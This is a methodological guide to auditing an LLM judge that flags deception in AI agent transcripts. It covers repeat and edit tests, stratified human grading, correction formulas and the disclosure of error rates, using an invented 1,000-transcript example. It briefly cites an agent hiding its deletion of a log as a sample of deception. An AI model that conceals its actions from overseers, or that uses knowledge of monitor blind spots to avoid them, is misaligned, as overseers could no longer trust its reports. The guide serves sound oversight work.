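Human labels are fallible, but with the checks from earlier sections they let a tester estimate how far a judge's results are from the true rate of bad behaviour. In an invented example, a judge scores 1,000 agent transcripts, each from a different seed instruction, for deception on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as a flag, and the judge flags 120 transcripts, or 12%. A transcript is bad if careful human readers would call it deceptive, and good otherwise.

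### Testing the judge before people grade anything

The tester first writes down the judge's exact version and settings, the full rubric, the cut-off and the rule for failed calls, and keeps them fixed throughout the audit. The tester should also leave out any transcripts used to refine the rubric, because the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones.

Next, the tester queries the judge again on 60 transcripts it flagged and 60 it passed. (The earlier section on repeated queries covers how many repeats to use.) Suppose the judge flags 54 of the first group again and passes 59 of the second. At those rates, a rerun of the full set would remove about 12 flags and add about 15, changing roughly 27 of the 1,000 verdicts. If the judge has stayed the same, the numbers of removed and added flags should be about equal. If many more flags disappeared than appeared, the tester should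 check whether the provider has changed the model.

Repeats are useful only if the judge generates its answer afresh each time. Evaluation software often saves a model's responses in a cache and returns the saved one when it receives the same request, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which describes a transcript-analysis tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, recommends starting each repeat with an empty cache.

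In this audit, the judge grades transcripts one at a time, so there are no pairs to swap. A tester who also has the judge compare transcripts side by side would show it each pair in both orders.

The tester then makes harmless edits to the same 120 transcripts, such as renaming the server. If 7 of the 60 flagged transcripts now pass and 1 of the 60 that passed is now flagged, the edits have changed hardly more verdicts than a rerun did. Transect can also replace the names of the rubric's categories with neutral codes while keeping their definitions, to test whether the judge relies on the names. A few harmful edits are also worth adding, such as removing an agent's admission that it deleted a log, which should raise the deception score.

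### Grading flagged and passed transcripts

People now grade a random sample from each group: 90 of the 120 flagged transcripts and 240 of the 880 that passed. The tester shuffles the two groups together and hides the judge's verdicts so that they can't influence the graders. Suppose the results are:

| Judge's verdict | In the set | Graded | Bad, according to people | Estimated bad in the set | Estimated good in the set |
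|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 120 | 90 | 56 | 74.7 | 45.3 |
| Pass | 880 | 240 | 5 | 18.3 | 861.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 61 | 93.0 | 907.0 |

The last two columns scale each group up to its full size. Each graded flag represents 1.3 transcripts, and each graded pass represents 3.7. The estimated true rate is 9.3%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%.

We can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the same columns. Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that the judge flags, here 74.7 out of 93.0, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of good transcripts that it passes, here 861.7 out of 907.0, or 0.95.

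The raw counts give a sensitivity of 56 out of 61, or 0.92, and a specificity of 235 out of 269, or 0.87. Both figures are wrong for the full set, because flagged transcripts make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

Only the passed transcripts can reveal what the judge missed. Suppose people had graded all 120 flags, confirmed 75 and stopped there. Each of these situations would have given them the same result:

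| Bad transcripts the judge missed | Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.5% |
| 19 | 80% | 9.4% |
| 75 | 50% | 15.0% |

The precision correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation. A small sample of passes doesn't help much either. If people grade 60 passed transcripts and find nothing wrong, up to about 5% of the 880 could still be bad, or 43 missed transcripts. Even in the main example, the estimate of 18 misses rests on five transcripts. Its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 42 misses, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 64% to 90%.

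### Deriving the corrected rate

Suppose the tester later runs the same judge on a new set that nobody has graded. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new set, they are enough to correct its flagged rate. Let *t* be the true rate. The judge flags a share of the bad transcripts equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the good ones equal to 1 − specificity, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

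Collecting the terms in *t* gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *t* + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models. With a flagged rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%.

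For the original 1,000 transcripts, the formula gives the same answer as scaling up the human grades, so it adds nothing. With the unweighted values of 0.92 and 0.87, it gives a true rate of about −1%. A negative rate means at least one input is wrong, either by chance or because the error rates were estimated from unsuitable transcripts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, false alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of 20%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, so the judge will usually overestimate how often a fairly safe model misbehaves.

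### Why specificity matters most

When most transcripts are good, a small change in specificity affects many more of them than a small change in sensitivity does. With the flagged rate still at 12%, the corrected rate changes as follows:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0% |

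Changing sensitivity by ten points in either direction moves the result by less than two points, but lowering specificity by five points cuts it by more than two-thirds. At a specificity of 0.88, false alarms would account for all the flags.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the judge grades *n* transcripts, and people have separately labelled *m*₁ bad and *m*₀ good ones to measure its error rates, then

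variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

where *f* is the flagged rate, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. With 1,000 judged transcripts and 100 human labels of each kind, uncertainty about specificity makes up 77% of the variance and uncertainty about sensitivity less than 3%. The rest comes from the flagged rate itself. With the adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 2% to 15%. A report that gave only the 9.3% would make the result look far more precise than it is.

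*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data, though from scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The researchers then used these figures to correct GPT-5.4's results on 65,704 pairs. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the 95% interval for specificity is 91% to 99%, so the false-alarm rate could be from 1% to 9%.

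To calculate intervals, the researchers repeated the analysis 10,000 times with randomly redrawn data, a method called bootstrapping. They redrew whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. A safety tester with several transcripts per seed should redraw whole seeds for the same reason.

### When error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new transcripts as on the ones people labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a tester measures a judge's error rates on one target model and applies them to another.

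Suppose the old model has a true rate of 9.3% and the new one is safer, at 8.0%, but the new model's writing style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. The judge flags 13.8% of the new model's transcripts, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 11.7%. The safer model looks worse, and the gap between the models is wider after the correction than in the raw flagged rates.

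Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice test questions. He measured the judges' quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. On biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

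J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so any error in the numerator grows as J shrinks. The invented judge's J of 0.75 makes such errors a third larger, and a J of 0.09 would make them about eleven times larger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires, at minimum, that the judge flag bad items more often than good ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. This requires people to label some transcripts from every model.

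Once the tester has those labels, another method, called PPI++, becomes available. It starts with the human result on the graded sample and adjusts it for how typical the sample was:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample).

PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people call 11% of a random sample bad, while the judge flags 14% of the sample but only 12% of the full set. The sample was probably worse than average, so with a λ of 0.6 the estimate falls to 9.8%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was weak or its error rates differed between models. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI++ can be biased if the graded sample and the full set come from different sources. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle this, provided the judge's error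 rates are the same in both.

### Spending a fixed number of human labels

Suppose the tester can afford only 200 human labels. The approximate margins of error for the true rate, using the figures from the example, are:

| Use of the 200 labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 63 flagged and 137 passed transcripts from the set itself | ±2.6 points |
| 200 random transcripts from the set, ignoring the judge | ±4.0 points |
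| A separate set of 168 good and 32 bad transcripts, then the correction formula | ±5.1 points |
| A separate set of 100 good and 100 bad transcripts, then the correction formula | ±5.9 points |

Sampling flagged and passed transcripts from the set itself gives the most precise result. The best split of labels between the two groups depends on how large and how mixed each group is. The flagged group makes up only 12% of the set but gets about a third of the labels, because it contains many good and bad transcripts.

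In this example, measuring the judge on separate transcripts gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Separate measurement makes sense mainly when the tester can reuse the same labels for many sets, and only if the judge's error rates stay the same across them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, good and bad, and using the results to divide the rest. The best ratio in this example is about five good transcripts to each bad one, because specificity matters more than sensitivity.

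The tester should also have two people independently grade some of the same transcripts. Lee and colleagues' formula treats the human labels as correct, so its margins of error don't account for disagreement between graders.

### Choosing which verdicts to check with AURA

Random samples are best for estimating a rate, but a tester may also want to find and correct individual mistakes. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, describe a method for this that works on pairwise judgements. It estimates the probability that people would agree with each of the judge's choices, and selects the comparisons that people should check:

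1. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, turns each comparison into a list of numbers. These describe how the answer the judge preferred differs from the other one.
2. A small neural network learns from the human labels collected so far and estimates how likely people are to agree with each verdict. It also learns from AURA's own most confident estimates.
3. AURA adjusts these estimates by looking at similar comparisons. Comparisons with trusted results pass a limited amount of evidence to similar ones that are still uncertain.
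4. AURA ranks the unchecked comparisons and sends those at the top to people. It then returns to step 2, and stops when the estimates settle or the labels run out.

At the end, AURA reverses any verdict for which the estimated probability of agreement is below 50%.

The ranking in step 4 combines four quantities. The first is uncertainty, 1 − |2*q* − 1|, where *q* is the estimated probability of agreement. It is 1 when *q* is 50% and 0.1 when *q* is 95%. The other three are how much the network could learn from the label, how different the comparison is from the ones people have already checked, and how much evidence it received in step 3.

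Zhang and colleagues tested AURA on chatbot answers with five judges. It improved the judges' agreement with people in every setting they report. On coding questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 human labels for 2,949 comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B, a much weaker judge, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels for 8,884 comparisons. Simpler methods did worse on both sets, even with several times as many labels.

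Choosing the comparisons carefully contributed little to these gains. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 3.33 points when AURA chose what people checked and by 2.80 points when the choice was random, a difference of about 15 verdicts out of 2,820. When the researchers left the neural network untrained, random choice did better than AURA's. Passing evidence between similar comparisons contributed far more. Without it, AURA made the judge at least 10 points less accurate.

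AURA's corrections can also make verdicts less accurate when right and wrong verdicts look alike. This happened in simulations where the two groups overlapped and each comparison had many features. The tests used general text and excluded ties. Agent transcripts could be harder, because the sign of a wrong verdict may be one message among hundreds, and the reward model would have to represent it.

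A tester also can't calculate sensitivity and specificity from the comparisons AURA selects. AURA picks unusual and uncertain cases, and the others have no chance of selection, so reweighting can't correct the bias. In an audit with 400 labels, the tester could use 330 for the random samples described above and 70 for cases chosen by a method like AURA. Only the labels from the random samples should count towards the error rates.

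### Keeping records with Transect

An audit produces several kinds of verdict that are easy to mix up, including first answers, repeats, votes and later corrections. Transect keeps them separate. It divides a long agent transcript into phases, labels what the agent was doing in each, and links every label to the original messages.

A tester can call one judge once, call it several times, or call a panel of different judges once each. Transect doesn't allow repeats and a panel in the same vote, because repeats measure one judge's stability and a panel measures agreement between judges. It stores each answer with the model's name and the repeat number. It also records failed calls, so testers can tell whether a unanimous result came from five judges or from only one because the other four calls failed. Transect issues a warning if agreement between repeats averages below 80% or above 95%.

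When there is only one judge, a second model call (the verifier) can review some of its labels. It reviews those with stated confidence or agreement below 0.6 and a random sample of the others, 5% by default. It can change a label only if its own stated confidence is at least 0.6. Transect records why it reviewed each label, the original and proposed labels, the verifier's confidence and whether the label changed.

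Changes in the random selection are especially informative because they suggest that labels that looked safe may also be unreliable. But the verifier's agreement is weak evidence that a label is right, because the verifier sees the first answer and is by default the same model as the judge.

Pilditch and colleagues also show what an institute can disclose about its own judge. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 580 outputs from an agent doing AI research, querying it five times per output. Each query included up to three outputs before and after the one being labelled. All five labels matched for 474 outputs (81.7%). They publish the category definitions and identify the least stable categories. They don't report sensitivity or specificity, because no people labelled the outputs independently, and they state that the labels' validity is not established. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7,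 so the model was labelling its own outputs. The labels describe research activities such as debugging, so the 81.7% doesn't measure consistency on safety verdicts.

### Changing the judge

Changing the judge's version, its prompt, the cut-off or how much of the transcript it receives makes it a new measuring instrument, even if the rubric stays the same. Fiedler cites industry guidance to rerun the same human-labelled set whenever the judge changes.

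Suppose the developer in the example replaces its judge before testing its next model. The old judge flagged 12% of the old model's transcripts, and the new judge flags 9% of the new model's. To compare the two models by the same standard, the developer has the new judge regrade the old model's 1,000 stored transcripts. It flags 8.3% of them, so the new model is slightly worse by that standard, although the change of judge made it look better.

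The human labels on the stored transcripts explain the difference. The new judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, so it misses more bad transcripts but raises fewer false alarms. If those rates hold for the new model, its corrected rate is 10.3%, compared with 9.3% for the old model. Each figure is uncertain by several points, so the developer can't be sure that the new model is worse, but it has no grounds for claiming an improvement.

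A reference set should contain good, bad and borderline transcripts, and the developer should not use it to develop the rubric. The developer should regrade the set several times with each judge, so that ordinary noise doesn't look like a difference between versions. Regrading it from time to time also makes sense when the judge supposedly hasn't changed, because a provider may alter a model without changing its name. New models may misbehave in ways the old transcripts don't contain, so each round of testing should add some newly labelled transcripts. Comparisons over time should still use the original transcripts.

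### What a published result should state

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the result and to judge whether it applies to another model. For the invented audit, the minimum would be:

| Item | What the tester reports |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact version and settings, full rubric, cut-off of 6, one query per transcript |
| Material | 1,000 complete transcripts from 1,000 seeds, how the tester chose the seeds, number of failed calls |
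| Raw result | 120 flags (12%) |
| Repeat consistency | One further query each: 6 of 60 flags and 1 of 60 passes changed |
| Harmless edits | 7 of 60 flags and 1 of 60 passes changed |
| Human grading | Who graded, that they couldn't see the verdicts, and how often they agreed with each other |
| Human results | 56 of 90 flags and 5 of 240 passes were bad |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.80 (0.64 to 0.90, from uncertainty about misses alone), specificity 0.95, both measured on this target model |
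| Corrected result | 9.3%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 12% |
| Changes | Any change of judge, prompt or rubric since the last published result, and both versions' results on the reference set |
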